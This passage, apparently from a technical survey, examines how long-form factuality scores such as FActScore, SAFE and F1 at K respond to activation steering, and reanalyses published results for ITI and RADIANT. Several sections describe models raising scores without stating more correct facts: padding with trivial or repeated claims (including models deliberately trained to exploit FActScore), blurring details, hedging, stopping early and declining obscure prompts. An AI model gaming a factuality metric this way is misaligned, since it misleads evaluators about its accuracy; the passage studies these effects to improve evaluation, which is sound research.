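Zhao and colleagues attribute FActScore's low agreement mainly to its limited source. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, FActScore rejected the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, because his name is on the film's Wikipedia page but not on Flaherty's. Min and colleagues had found a smaller problem. They searched the web for 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support, and found that three were true.

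A steering test requires scoring many answers. At these rates, scoring answers to 250 LongFact prompts with and without steering would take SAFE about 240 hours without parallel processing and cost nearly $250. Each additional steering strength would add about 120 hours and nearly $125.

A verdict of "not supported" usually means the scorer found too little evidence, not that the claim is false. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against search results, and 55% were supported, 2.8% were contradicted and the rest were inconclusive. A steered model can therefore raise its precision by keeping to well-documented details, even if the obscure details it drops are true.

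Checking claims one at a time also misses errors in how they fit together. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a paragraph about Dick Hanley, a name shared by more than one person. Wikipedia supports each claim separately, so the paragraph gets a FActScore of 100%, even though the scorer never tests whether the claims describe the same man.

### Repeating a score with open models

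The original FActScore software depends on commercial models that their owner can change or withdraw, so later researchers may be unable to repeat a measurement. Lage and Ostermann (2025) replaced these models with openly available ones in *OpenFActScore*, and recommend Olmo for extracting claims and Gemma for checking them.

Four open models were tested as checkers on the claims from the original human study. For ChatGPT's biographies, the human score was 58.3%, while Qwen gave 49.7%, Llama 3.1 56.7%, Gemma 60.0% and Olmo 78.4%. The biographies were the same each time, so the choice of checker alone moved the score by almost 29 points.

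The recommended pair gave ten models lower scores than the original software did. GPT-4, for example, scored 50.1% with the pair and 73.1% and 59.9% with the two original versions. The pair's scores had a correlation above 0.99 with those of both original versions and ranked the models in nearly the same order, although one original version put ChatGPT half a point ahead of GPT-4 and the open pair put GPT-4 first. This is good evidence that open scorers can separate strong models from weak ones, but weaker evidence that they can detect a difference of one or two points between steered and unsteered versions of the same model, because the ten models' scores were much further apart, ranging from 9% to 50%.

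Anyone repeating a FActScore test should also keep the date of the reference source fixed. Min and colleagues used a copy of Wikipedia from April 2023, and so did a steering study published in 2026. A correct claim about a later event would count as unsupported when checked against that copy.

### Empty and garbled answers

An answer with no claims has no precision, because the formula would divide zero by zero. FActScore leaves refusals out of the average. F1 at *K* gives zero to any answer without a supported claim and keeps it in the average, so refusing more often lowers the score. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* adds one to the denominator of precision, which gives an empty answer zero. The added one also lowers the scores of short answers more than those of long ones, so an answer with one claim, which is correct, scores 50%, and an answer with 50 claims, all correct, scores 98%.

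Steering adds another case, because steering too strongly can make a model write nonsense. Fichtel, Prange and Wachsmuth (2026) had this problem in *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation*, when they steered models toward explanations for particular readers, such as philosophers or game developers. They measured factuality with Lage and Ostermann's software, although their vectors were unrelated to truthfulness. The model that extracts claims failed to produce any claims from some nonsensical answers. The software had no rule for such cases, so Fichtel and colleagues set the score to zero.

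With Qwen2.5-7B, factuality on science questions was 0.322 without steering, 0.126 with an earlier steering method, and 0.264 with the paper's own method. Garbled text may not explain the whole drop. When asked to explain DNA to game developers under the earlier method, the model wrote readable code that defined a class called "DNA" but did not explain DNA.

How garbled answers are scored can affect whether steering appears to work. Suppose a steered model answers 100 prompts, 20 of them with gibberish, and has a precision of 60% on the other 80. Its overall precision is 48% if the gibberish counts as zero and 60% if it is left out. If the unsteered model scores 55%, steering appears to lower precision under the first rule and raise it under the second. Repetition can also inflate a steered model's score, because a scorer that does not remove duplicates counts each repeat of a true sentence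 as another supported claim.

### Whether the important facts are there

Recall at *K* measures output, because it counts supported claims without checking which facts a good answer should contain. The short biography of Mary I that omits how she became queen could get full recall if it listed enough of her titles. *Beyond Precision* addresses this by building a list of reference facts for each prompt. Its method retrieves documents about the topic, extracts facts from them and merges duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 puts each rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and a weighted sum of the two gives the fact's importance. The resulting score is:

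importance-weighted recall = (total importance of the facts covered) / (total importance of all reference facts)

Suppose Marsh's list has five facts: that she was a botanist (importance 2), that she discovered mosses (2), her year of birth (1), her school (0.5) and her home town (0.5). An answer that gives the first three covers 60% of the facts but 83% of the importance. An answer that leaves out the mosses and adds the school and home town covers 80% of the facts but only 67% of the importance. Recall at *K* would be higher for the second answer, since it has four supported claims instead of three.

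*Beyond Precision* tested six models. With every fact weighted equally, their recall was 3.0% to 10.9% on biographies and 30.3% to 44.4% on LongFact. The models covered the few facts ranked most important more reliably than the full set. The paper concludes that models generally do much better on precision than on recall, but three of the six had higher recall than precision on LongFact.

The biography figures are low enough to raise doubts about the reference facts. GPT-4o-mini made roughly 29 claims per biography but covered only about one of the 11.4 reference facts on average (9.1%). The instructions for extracting those facts call for specific or unusual details and discourage general statements, so the lists may omit some of the basic details that a biography normally gives. Precision was also low, at 13.3%, while Zhao and colleagues measured 90.5% to 94.5% for GPT-4o, a larger model,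 on the same 183 people. The difference in models is unlikely to explain most of that gap. The method is better suited to comparing steered and unsteered answers against one fixed list than to measuring how complete a model's biographies are.

*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) also starts from a list of what an answer should contain, but it separates missing facts from contradicted ones. Its benchmark, GAMUT, gives 1 point for a fact the answer states correctly, 0.5 for a partly correct one, 0 for a missing one and −2 for a contradicted one. It divides the total by the number of facts, counting each contradicted fact twice, and then combines the results across tiers of facts.

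Suppose an unsteered model states six of the ten facts in one tier correctly and contradicts the other four. Its score is (6 − 8) / (6 + 8), or −0.14. Contradictions count double because a confident error can do a reader more harm than a gap. If steering removes the four errors, the score rises to 0.60, although the answer contains no additional correct facts. If steering corrects all four, the score is 1. But correcting only three would give 0.64, nearly the same score as removing all four, so a steering test needs separate counts of correct, missing and contradicted facts as well as the total score.

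## How precision rises without more correct facts

Factual precision is *P* = *C* / (*C* + *W*), where *C* is the number of correct claims and *W* is the number of wrong claims. For simplicity, *W* includes every claim that the source does not support.

A model's precision *P* rises when it corrects a wrong claim, but also when it leaves the claim out or adds easy true ones. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model may get a higher FActScore by abstaining too often or stating fewer facts, which is undesirable. Steering could raise precision in any of these ways, so higher precision is weak evidence that the steered model recalls more facts.

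### When an extra claim lowers the score

Suppose an answer has *n* claims, *C* of them correct, and the model adds one more that has probability *q* of being correct. Expected precision changes from *C*/*n* to (*C* + *q*)/(*n* + 1), which is an increase only if *q* is greater than the current precision, *C*/*n*.

An answer with 22 correct claims out of 25 has a precision of 0.88. Adding a claim that is 80% likely to be right lowers the expected precision to 22.8/26, or 0.877, even though the reader would probably gain a correct fact. Removing a claim raises expected precision whenever the claim's chance of being right is below the answer's current precision. Each such removal also raises the precision that the remaining claims are compared with, so removing claims that were worth keeping before may now raise it further. A model that kept applying this rule would end up stating only the claim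 it was most sure of. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* makes a similar point about training, noting that one correct fact and 50 correct facts both have perfect precision, but the single fact is much easier to produce.

The threshold for adding a claim is lower under F1 at *K*. While the number of correct claims is below *K*, F1 equals 2*C*/(*n* + *K*), and an extra claim raises its expected value if *q* is greater than *C*/(*n* + *K*), which is half the current F1. For an answer with an F1 of 0.70, any claim with more than a 35% chance of being right is worth including. Once the answer has *K* correct claims, recall cannot rise further, so F1 depends on precision alone and the threshold returns to roughly *P*.

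### Several ways to reach 83%

Take a biography with 21 correct and nine wrong claims, which has a precision of 70%. With *K* set to 30, its F1 is also 0.70. Here are five changes that steering might make to it:

| Change | Correct | Wrong | Precision | F1 at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unsteered) | 21 | 9 | 70.0% | 0.700 |
| Four errors corrected | 25 | 5 | 83.3% | 0.833 |
| Six correct and six wrong claims omitted | 15 | 3 | 83.3% | 0.625 |
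| Text stops after the 20th claim | 16 | 4 | 80.0% | 0.640 |
| Four errors blurred into safe generalities | 25 | 5 | 83.3% | 0.833 |
| 24 trivial or repeated truths added | 45 | 9 | 83.3% | 0.909 |

Correction and omission give the same precision, but F1 rises with correction and falls with omission, because the version with omissions has lost six correct claims. F1 is misleading for the last two rows. Replacing a wrong birth year with "born in the twentieth century" raises F1 as much as correcting the year, since both turn a wrong claim into a supported one. The padded biography has the highest F1 because 24 trivial truths are enough to give it full recall.

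### The precision of the lost claims

When steering shortens an answer, a simple ratio measures how well it chose what to cut. Let *N* be the total number of claims, with 0 marking the unsteered answers and 1 the steered ones. The precision of the net removed claims is:

*R* = (*C*₀ − *C*₁) / (*N*₀ − *N*₁)

This is the number of correct claims lost divided by the number of all claims lost. In the omission example, *R* is 6/12, or 50%. The gain in precision follows from it:

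*P*₁ − *P*₀ = (*P*₀ − *R*) × (*N*₀ − *N*₁) / *N*₁

In the example, this is 0.20 × 12/18, or 13.3 points. If *R* equals the old precision, the gain is zero, and the cut is no better than deleting claims at random.

Any shorter answer with higher precision must have an *R* below *P*₀, so the size of the gap is what matters. A model that removed five wrong claims and nothing else would reach 84% precision with an *R* of zero. The omission version reaches almost the same precision but loses six correct claims. *R* is negative when an answer becomes shorter but contains more correct claims than before, a result that omission alone cannot produce.

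Calculating the ratio requires totals over all the answers, because FActScore averages a separate percentage for each answer. Researchers have published suitable claim counts for biographies steered with ITI. The ratio also shows only net changes. If a steered model dropped 16 claims and added four, the totals would show a loss of 12. Identifying which claims were dropped, changed or added requires matching the claims in the steered and unsteered answers.

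### Dropping details and stopping early

A model that omits uncertain details usually keeps the sentence but drops its most specific part. For example, it writes that Glover Teixeira became an American citizen but leaves out the date. In the data, wrong claims then disappear without correct ones replacing them, and dates, numbers and names become rarer. The number of supported claims is a better measure of detail than word count, because a model can keep an answer long by filling it with false claims, as *Learning to Reason for Factuality* points out.

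In the same paper's experiments, training models only for factual precision led to much shorter and less detailed answers. The researchers also built a training set of paired answers to teach a model to prefer the more factual answer in each pair. That answer tended to be shorter because it lacked the false statements, so a model could learn to prefer brevity. To reduce this risk, they kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by about 10% or less.

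The main method trained the model with rewards for precision, for the number of correct claims (on a logarithmic scale) and for giving a better overall answer than the original model. Across six benchmarks, average precision rose by 23.1 points and the number of correct claims rose by 23%. This is not evidence for steering, because training changes the model's weights, but it shows that both numbers can rise together. The same pattern should appear if steering improves recall.

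Stopping early raises precision because later claims tend to be less accurate. Suppose the 30 claims in the example fall into three consecutive groups of ten, with nine, seven and five correct. An answer that stops after 20 claims has a precision of 80%, and one that stops after ten has 90%, although its F1 at 30 is only 0.45.

Stopping after 20 claims gives an *R* of 50%, the same as in the omission example, even though the model may not have identified any doubtful claims. An *R* well below the old precision therefore doesn't prove that a model can identify which of its claims are doubtful. A comparison at matched length would reveal early stopping, because the first 20 claims would be as accurate as they were without steering.

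### Trivial and repeated claims

Padding can raise precision by much more than the 13 points in the example. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained two models to exploit it. They wrote a few sample biographies by hand. Some consisted of obvious facts, while others repeated easy facts in different words and listed alternatives where a fact was uncertain. Mistral-7B, a small open model, then wrote many more in each style, and the researchers trained Mistral and the much weaker GPT-2 on the results. They scored the biographies with FActScore, with and without a filter of their own:

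| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetition | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 scored 28 points higher by stating obvious facts than Mistral did with ordinary biographies. Repetition helped GPT-2 much less, and Jiang and colleagues suspect that it only helps a model that can already produce a true fact about the person. The problem remained after switching to SAFE, which gave Mistral 61.7% for ordinary biographies and 84.8% for biographies made of obvious facts.

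In a second experiment, they falsified about half of the supported claims in good biographies and then appended sentences from the trained models. With enough of these sentences, the damaged biographies scored higher than the undamaged ones on ordinary FActScore, but they never did with CORE.

CORE selects claims after the extraction step and before the checking step. It requires that a minimum share of the selected claims follow from the text they came from, and that no selected claim imply another, so a paraphrase counts only once. Among the selections that meet these conditions, it chooses the one with the most information in total. The information in a claim *c* is:

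−log *P*(*c* | *h*)

Here *h* is a statement that is true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". CORE uses whichever of these statements makes *c* most likely. A claim that is nearly certain given *h* scores close to zero, and CORE leaves out any claim that follows from *h*.

CORE works well against repetition and truisms, but less well against blurring, which replaces a specific statement with a general one. "Born in the twentieth century" does not follow from being famous, so CORE may keep it and count it as much as an exact year. Blurring is easier to find by matching claims between the answers with and without steering and checking whether any have become more general.

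The experiments show that the scorers can reward padding, but not that steering causes it, since Jiang and colleagues trained their models to pad. Even so, researchers cannot use such a scorer to rule out padding in steered answers. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) offers an easy check from research on summaries. It adds phrases without factual content, such as an assertion that the summary agrees with its source, to see whether they raise the score. A steering researcher could append similar phrases to the unsteered answers. If the score rises, steering could also raise it merely by changing the style. Researchers could count duplicate claims as a further safeguard.

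### How extractors treat hedges

Elin Marsh, the invented botanist, joined Kew Gardens in 1958. Suppose an unsteered model writes that she joined in 1955, and a steered model writes that she "may have joined Kew Gardens in 1955". The second version conveys uncertainty more honestly, but it contains no more correct information. Whether it scores better depends largely on how the scoring method treats the words "may have".

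Suppose steering hedges four of the nine errors in the 30-claim example and changes nothing else. There are then four possible outcomes:

- The extractor removes the hedge, and the checker judges the bare claim. Precision stays at 70%.
- The extractor drops the hedged claims because it does not regard them as factual. Precision rises to 21/26, or 81%.
- The extractor keeps the hedge, and the checker accepts the claims as possibilities. Precision rises to 25/30, or 83%.
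- The extractor keeps the hedge, and the checker finds no evidence for the claims. Precision stays at 70%.

Scorers differ in how they handle hedges and conditions, and some don't specify a rule. The published instructions for *TriQua* (2026) require its extractor to keep hedge words such as "may" in the claim. *MedScore* (2025), which evaluates medical answers, treats an extracted claim as faulty if it lacks a condition or modifier from the original sentence. In one of its examples, the original sentence says that people who are told they have low fertility may still be able to conceive. The faulty claim keeps "may" but omits the condition about low fertility.

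Keeping "may" makes sense in medicine, where it often describes a real possibility that a source can confirm, such as a side effect that some patients get. In a biography, "may have joined in 1955" usually expresses the writer's doubt about a fixed fact. Reference works rarely confirm or deny that kind of doubt, so the checker has to decide what would count as support.

VeriScore's definition of a verifiable claim does not resolve the question. Song and colleagues define such a claim as a single event or state with all the modifiers needed to identify it, and their extractor ignores advice, fiction and opinion. Marsh's arrival at Kew is an event, but it is unclear whether "may have" is a necessary modifier or a sign of opinion. People also disagree about such words. Song and colleagues found that one cause of their annotators' differing verdicts was a claim with "can" and evidence with "could".

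Hedges and disclaimers can also lower a score. In the FActScore study, PerplexityAI wrote that the life of Zamfir Arbore "is not well-documented, and there is little information available about him". The annotators counted this as an unsupported claim. One scorer could therefore reward a cautious answer for avoiding an error, while another penalises it for the disclaimer.

A researcher can check how a scorer treats hedges by giving it a few dozen sentences in hedged and unhedged versions before the main test. It is also practical to count hedges in the answers. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to extract them from single sentences, including words such as "might" and phrases such as "1964 is what comes to mind". The count should be per claim, because more hedges do not always mean more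 caution. *REAL* reports that steering with the attention heads ITI selects can add speculation and unsupported claims, and a model that speculates more may also hedge more.

### Steering the hedges directly

Steering can also control hedging. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction in a model's activations that governs how much doubt the model expresses. They used short factual questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA.

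For each question, they sampled several answers, and a larger model rated how much uncertainty each answer expressed. They took the questions with the highest and lowest ratings. At each layer, the steering vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations at the last token of the question, scaled to length 1. Adding the vector made the models express more uncertainty, and subtracting it made them express less. Vectors from the three question sets were similar from the middle layers onward, and the TriviaQA vector also worked on the other two sets.

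The aim was to make a model's wording match its actual uncertainty. To measure the latter, Ji and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed the entropy of the groups, which is high when the answers disagree. They call this semantic uncertainty (SU) and the doubt expressed in words verbal uncertainty (VU). For answers that a detector flags as likely errors, their method sets the steering strength for a question *x* to:

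α(*x*) = SU(*x*) − VU(*x*)

Negative values become zero, and there is an upper limit. The method therefore steers only when the model's answers vary more than its wording admits. The averages over the three question sets were:

| Model | | Correct | Wrong | Confidently wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | before | 48.5% | 32.4% | 32.4% | 19.1% |
| | after | 46.4% | 25.7% | 22.3% | 27.9% |
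| Mistral-7B | before | 45.3% | 46.9% | 46.9% | 7.8% |
| | after | 43.4% | 35.4% | 29.1% | 21.2% |

For Llama, confident errors fell by about ten points. Roughly a third of that drop came from answers that were still wrong but now hedged, and the rest came from a fall in wrong answers. Wrong answers fell by 6.7 points and correct answers by 2.1, while refusals rose by 8.8, exactly the sum of the two. On average, then, steering turned errors into refusals without adding correct answers. The same happened with Mistral, and correct answers also fell slightly in the two other models that Ji and colleagues tested.

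Precision, the share of correct answers among the questions that Llama answered, still rose from 60% to 64%. The cut was quite selective, since only 24% (2.1/8.8) of the net removed answers were correct. This is useful for a reader who would rather have no answer than a wrong one, but it is not better recall. Ji and her co-authors say that their method does not necessarily correct wrong answers.

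Some of the effect came from disturbing the model, regardless of direction. A random vector of the same strength reduced Llama's confident errors on TriviaQA from 23.3% to 20.1%, about three-quarters of the reduction achieved by the real vector, which brought them to 19.0%. On NQ-Open, the random vector reduced them from 40.2% to 35.2%, about a third of the real vector's reduction to 26.2%. Tests of truthfulness steering therefore also need a random vector of equal strength as a control.

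All these answers were at most a sentence long, and Ji and colleagues leave longer ones to future work. In a biography, a single steering strength per question would again be too coarse. Their hedging vector could still help explain a gain from truthfulness steering. If a truthfulness vector points in nearly the same direction, the gain may come mostly from caution. Researchers could remove the shared component and measure how much of the gain remains. For ITI, they would first have to map each head's direction into the residual stream, where Ji and colleagues measured their vector.

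### Declining the hardest prompts

A steered model can raise its average precision without changing a single biography that it writes. Suppose a test covers 50 well-known people, for whom the model's precision is 0.8, and 50 obscure people, for whom it is 0.4. The average is 0.60. If steering makes the model decline 40 of the obscure people, 60 biographies remain, and the average becomes:

(50 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.4) / 60 = 0.733

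Excluding refusals, average precision rises 13 points, from 0.60 to 0.73. Counting each refusal as zero gives 0.44, a loss of 16 points. If every biography has 30 claims, the number of correct claims falls from 1,800 to 1,320. A lower response rate and unchanged precision within each group of people are signs that the gain comes from refusals. Comparing only the prompts that both the steered and unsteered models answer would remove the apparent gain.

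Min and colleagues found a wider gap for ChatGPT than the modest one in this example, so refusing obscure prompts would have raised ChatGPT's average more. Uncertainty-based steering also seems to affect obscure subjects most. In Ji and colleagues' tests, Mistral's refusals rose from 15.4% to 43.6% on PopQA, which asks about many little-known subjects, but only from 1.9% to 6.2% on TriviaQA.

F1 at *K* penalises this behaviour heavily. *Only Say What You Know* compared several ways of making models more factual on five long-answer benchmarks. An abstention method lowered the average F1 of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 65.6 to 30.2, and its F1 on biographies from 39.9 to 21.9.

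A model can also decline to answer without explicitly refusing, by shifting to general remarks, as in the answer about Leon Wildes. An automatic filter for refusals would miss such answers.

### Whether selective omission is an improvement

Leaving out doubtful claims can be the right thing to do. An invented drug dose may do much more harm than a missing one, and a reader who cannot check an answer may prefer 10 reliable claims to 20 of mixed quality. Suppose a correct claim adds 1 to an answer's value and a wrong one subtracts *c*. A claim is then worth stating if its chance of being right is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*), which is two-thirds when *c* = 2. This threshold depends on how much harm an error does, while the threshold for raising precision depends on how accurate the rest of the answer is.

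With *c* = 2, the unsteered biography in the example scores 21 − 18, or 3 points. The version that omits six correct and six wrong claims scores 9, and the corrected version scores 15. With *c* = 1, the three scores are 12, 12 and 20, so omitting claims doesn't raise the score.

*Only Say What You Know* describes a method that labels each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then revises the final answer so that it rests only on the reliable steps, removing or toning down the rest. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this raised the average factuality score from 67.8% to 79.8%. A check found that 96% of the revised answers contained nothing beyond the original reasoning and answer, so almost none of the gain can have come from new information.

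The researchers then trained models on such revised answers. Qwen3-8B's average F1 rose from 65.6 to 69.1, and its F1 on biographies from 39.9 to 49.7. F1 penalises missing facts, but the model could have made these gains without stating more correct ones. At an F1 of about 40, removing any claim with less than a 20% chance of being right raises the expected score, and a small model writing about obscure people may make many such claims.

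None of this supports the expression hypothesis. Selective omission shows that a model, or some signal in its activations, can distinguish doubtful claims from reliable ones. With better recall, the correct date replaces the wrong one. Only better recall helps a reader who needs the date, and that reader may not notice a silent omission.

There are also simpler ways to omit claims than steering. Huang describes conformal factuality, a method that scores the claims in a finished draft and makes the answer less specific to keep errors within a statistical limit. Like steering, it can leave an uninformative answer, because, as Huang notes, the guarantee does not cover informativeness. But it acts on individual claims and does not change the model's activations. If a steering vector's gain comes from omission, the vector should be tested on whether it loses fewer correct claims than such a filter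 at the same precision.

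## Vectors fitted on TruthfulQA and tested on LongFact

An appendix to the RADIANT paper contains the most direct test of whether steering learned from trick questions helps with long answers. Nguyen and colleagues had no labelled true and false answers for LongFact, so they could not fit ITI or RADIANT to it. Instead, they applied the edits they had fitted on TruthfulQA to two open models, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, as the models answered 120 LongFact prompts.

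The prompts ask for a detailed description of an object, and answers often exceed a thousand tokens. The scoring code comes from *Integrative Decoding* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2024). Llama-3.1-70B splits each answer into claims, and GPT-4 judges each claim. *K* is 128.

### Results on 120 prompts

The first three columns of figures are from the paper. The last two are estimates of the average number of claims per answer, calculated from precision and from recall multiplied by 128.

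| Model | Steering | Precision | Recall at 128 | F1 at 128 | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | none | 87.54% | 55.42% | 69.02% | 70.9 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | ITI | 88.01% | 56.73% | 68.50% | 72.6 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | RADIANT | 88.52% | 56.17% | 70.13% | 71.9 | 9.3 |
| Mistral-7B | none | 88.18% | 59.23% | 72.15% | 75.8 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-7B | ITI | 87.82% | 58.73% | 72.20% | 75.2 | 10.4 |
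| Mistral-7B | RADIANT | 89.03% | 59.22% | 73.73% | 75.8 | 9.3 |

The claim counts are approximate, because the published precision is presumably an average of percentages and because recall is capped at 100%, so an answer with 150 correct claims counts as 128. The cap probably excludes few correct claims, since when Cheng and colleagues scored the same two models without steering, raising *K* from 128 to 178 added less than one correct claim per answer.

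Steering had very little effect. In answers of more than 80 claims, both methods changed the average by less than two correct claims and less than one wrong claim. With RADIANT, Qwen2 made about one more correct claim and about one fewer wrong claim, a tiny change in the direction the expression hypothesis predicts. Mistral made about one fewer wrong claim but no more correct ones. Replacing a wrong detail with a vague but true statement would produce the same figures as correcting it, so even the Qwen2 result would not prove better recall.

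Recall hardly fell, so the gains did not come from omitting large numbers of claims. Cheng and colleagues also tested a method that does omit many claims, in which the model writes a new answer from the parts that several of its sampled answers share. It raised Qwen2's precision from 90.0% to 91.3%, a slightly larger gain than RADIANT's, but recall fell from 57.1% to 38.6%, or from about 73 correct claims to 49. About 87% of the claims it removed were correct, so it did barely better than deleting claims at random.

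The scoring method can also detect large gains in correct claims. Integrative decoding, which Cheng and colleagues propose, samples 16 answers and then writes a final one, choosing each token by combining the predictions the model makes when given each sample. It raised Qwen2 from about 73 correct claims per answer to 82, and raised precision to 91.7%. Mistral also gained nine or ten correct claims. Some of these gains may come from longer answers, but they show that both models can state many more correct facts than they usually do. A lack of stored knowledge therefore doesn't explain why steering added so few.

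### A judge without sources

GPT-4 judges each LongFact claim from memory, without a Wikipedia page or search results. It receives the claim, the sentence it comes from and the whole answer, and replies yes or no. The precision figures therefore measure agreement with GPT-4, which may accept plausible errors about obscure details. It may also accept vague claims more readily than specific ones, so steering that made the wording vaguer could appear to improve accuracy.

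The splitting instructions also produce trivial claims. In one of their examples, a sentence about a music producer becomes nine claims, three of which state that Willie Nelson, Tim McGraw and Taylor Swift are artists. Such claims are nearly always true, so they raise precision and leave less room for steering to improve it.

LongFact is an easy test for these models. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked the same two models, without steering, to list five achievements of a computer scientist and had GPT-4 check them against material from Wikipedia. Only 29.1% of Qwen2's statements and 18.6% of Mistral's were correct. The two tests differ in subject, scoring unit and judging method, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But such biographies leave much more for a truthfulness vector to correct than the LongFact descriptions, which are already 88% accurate. Nguyen and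 colleagues did not test steering on biographies of this kind.

### The size of the noise

The paper gives no confidence intervals for LongFact, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose precision varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of an average over 120 prompts is then 10/√120, or 0.9 points. For a difference between two such averages, treated as independent, it is √2 times larger:

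standard error of the difference = 10 × √(2/120) ≈ 1.3 points

The four reported differences in precision are +0.5 and +1.0 for Qwen2 and −0.4 and +0.9 for Mistral, all smaller than one standard error. RADIANT improved both models, which is some evidence that it helps. However, its average gain is 0.9 points, and the standard error of that average is also 0.9 if the errors for the two models are independent.

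A smaller spread between prompts would make the result look better. The lowest plausible spread is about 3.6 points, which is what chance alone would produce if each claim were independently right with the same probability. With that spread, RADIANT's gains would be about two standard errors. Real answers vary more, because some topics are harder than others and errors on the same topic tend to occur together.

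Comparing the steered and unsteered answers prompt by prompt would also reduce the noise, since a hard prompt is hard for both. With a spread of 10 points, the two precision scores would need a correlation of about 0.86 for RADIANT's gain on Qwen2 to reach two standard errors. The paper doesn't report this correlation, and readers can't calculate it from the averages alone.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that ITI transfers well to Qwen2 and poorly to Mistral. But the score rose by half a point on Qwen2 and fell by less than half a point on Mistral, and random variation could easily produce both changes.

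The two papers also report different precision for the same unsteered models. Cheng and colleagues found 90.0% for Qwen2 and 91.2% for Mistral, about 2.5 and 3 points higher than the figures in the RADIANT paper. A different version of GPT-4 could cause these gaps and would affect steered and unsteered answers alike, so the gaps are not a direct measure of random error. But they are at least two and a half times as large as the biggest effect of steering, so anyone comparing a steered score from one paper with a baseline from another could mistake a decrease for an increase, or the reverse.

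### An inconsistency in the F1 scores

Most of the published F1 scores are too high for the precision and recall reported beside them. If F1 is an average over answers, it cannot exceed the F1 calculated from average precision and average recall. For example, if two answers both have 90% precision but have recall of 40% and 80%, their F1 scores are 55.4% and 84.7%, which average 70.0%. The F1 calculated from their average precision of 90% and average recall of 60% is 72.0%.

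| Model | Steering | Published F1 | Ceiling from precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | none | 69.02% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | ITI | 68.50% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | RADIANT | 70.13% | 68.7% |
| Mistral-7B | none | 72.15% | 70.9% |
| Mistral-7B | ITI | 72.20% | 70.4% |
| Mistral-7B | RADIANT | 73.73% | 71.1% |

Five of the six published scores exceed the ceiling, by 1.1 to 2.6 points. This result comes from recalculating with the published averages and is not a finding of the paper. The scoring method does not explain the excess, because the figures Cheng and colleagues report with it are consistent in 47 of 48 cases, and the exception is off by 0.2 points.

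The F1 scores may leave out a few failed answers that count as zero in the other columns, or they may come from a different run. There is some support for a different run, because the unsteered F1 scores are within 0.1 of those in *Integrative Decoding* (69.1% and 72.2%), even though precision and recall are both lower in the RADIANT paper. That match could be a coincidence, and only the scores for individual answers would show which explanation is right.

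The inconsistency matters because Nguyen and colleagues call RADIANT the most effective method overall based on its F1 scores. The published scores show RADIANT raising F1 by 1.1 points for Qwen2 and 1.6 for Mistral. When F1 is recalculated from average precision and recall, the gains are 0.9 and 0.3, and ITI scores slightly higher than RADIANT on Qwen2. Precision and recall are safer to use, as long as the error in F1 didn't affect them too.

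### Whether steering worked on TruthfulQA in these models

ITI did not work for Mistral on TruthfulQA, where researchers fitted the vector, so a poor result on LongFact would not show that the vector failed to transfer. The column headings in the Mistral table are probably swapped, like those for Qwen2. With the headings corrected, ITI lowered Mistral's truth score on TruthfulQA from 80.05% to 76.87% and its combined score from 67.20% to 62.30%. Both scores fall even if the headings are correct as printed. ITI also lowered both multiple-choice scores.

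ITI did not improve Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, so its slight loss on LongFact with that model is not clear evidence that gains on TruthfulQA fail to transfer. RADIANT raised Mistral's TruthfulQA score only slightly, from 80.05% to 81.94%.

The Qwen2 results are more informative. If the columns are swapped there too, ITI raised truth on TruthfulQA by 9.6 points and RADIANT by 13.4, but they raised precision on LongFact by only 0.5 and 1.0 points. Some of this difference was inevitable, since Qwen2 started at 64% on TruthfulQA and 88% on LongFact. Relative error reduction is a fairer comparison. RADIANT cut the share of untruthful answers on TruthfulQA by about 37%, but the share of wrong claims on LongFact by only about 8%.

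Results for ITI on newer models are mixed even on short questions. *HICD* (2025) tested ITI on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a later version of Mistral-7B, and describes the method as strong on TruthfulQA but weaker on most other datasets. Any test on long answers should therefore report the same model's TruthfulQA scores with and without steering.

### Subject matter and length

LongFact differs from TruthfulQA in both subject and length, so the shrinkage could come from either. A test with short questions on ordinary facts changes only the subject. Nguyen and colleagues ran such a test on Llama-7B, again with edits fitted on TruthfulQA. They used about 3,600 questions from NQOpen, an open-answer version of Natural Questions, and also tested TriviaQA. The model had to write its answers, unlike in the multiple-choice transfer tests of the original ITI paper. These are the percentages of true answers:

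| Steering | TruthfulQA | NQOpen | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.16% | 18.50% | 92.25% |
| ITI | 28.03% | 18.90% | 94.20% |
| RADIANT | 44.48% | 22.10% | 96.50% |

RADIANT's gain fell from 22.3 points on TruthfulQA to 3.6 on NQOpen, and ITI's fell from 5.9 to 0.4. Most of the benefit disappeared when the subject changed, even though the answers were still short. ITI's combined score on NQOpen fell from 17.16% to 16.97%, so its 0.4-point gain in truthfulness came with less informative answers.

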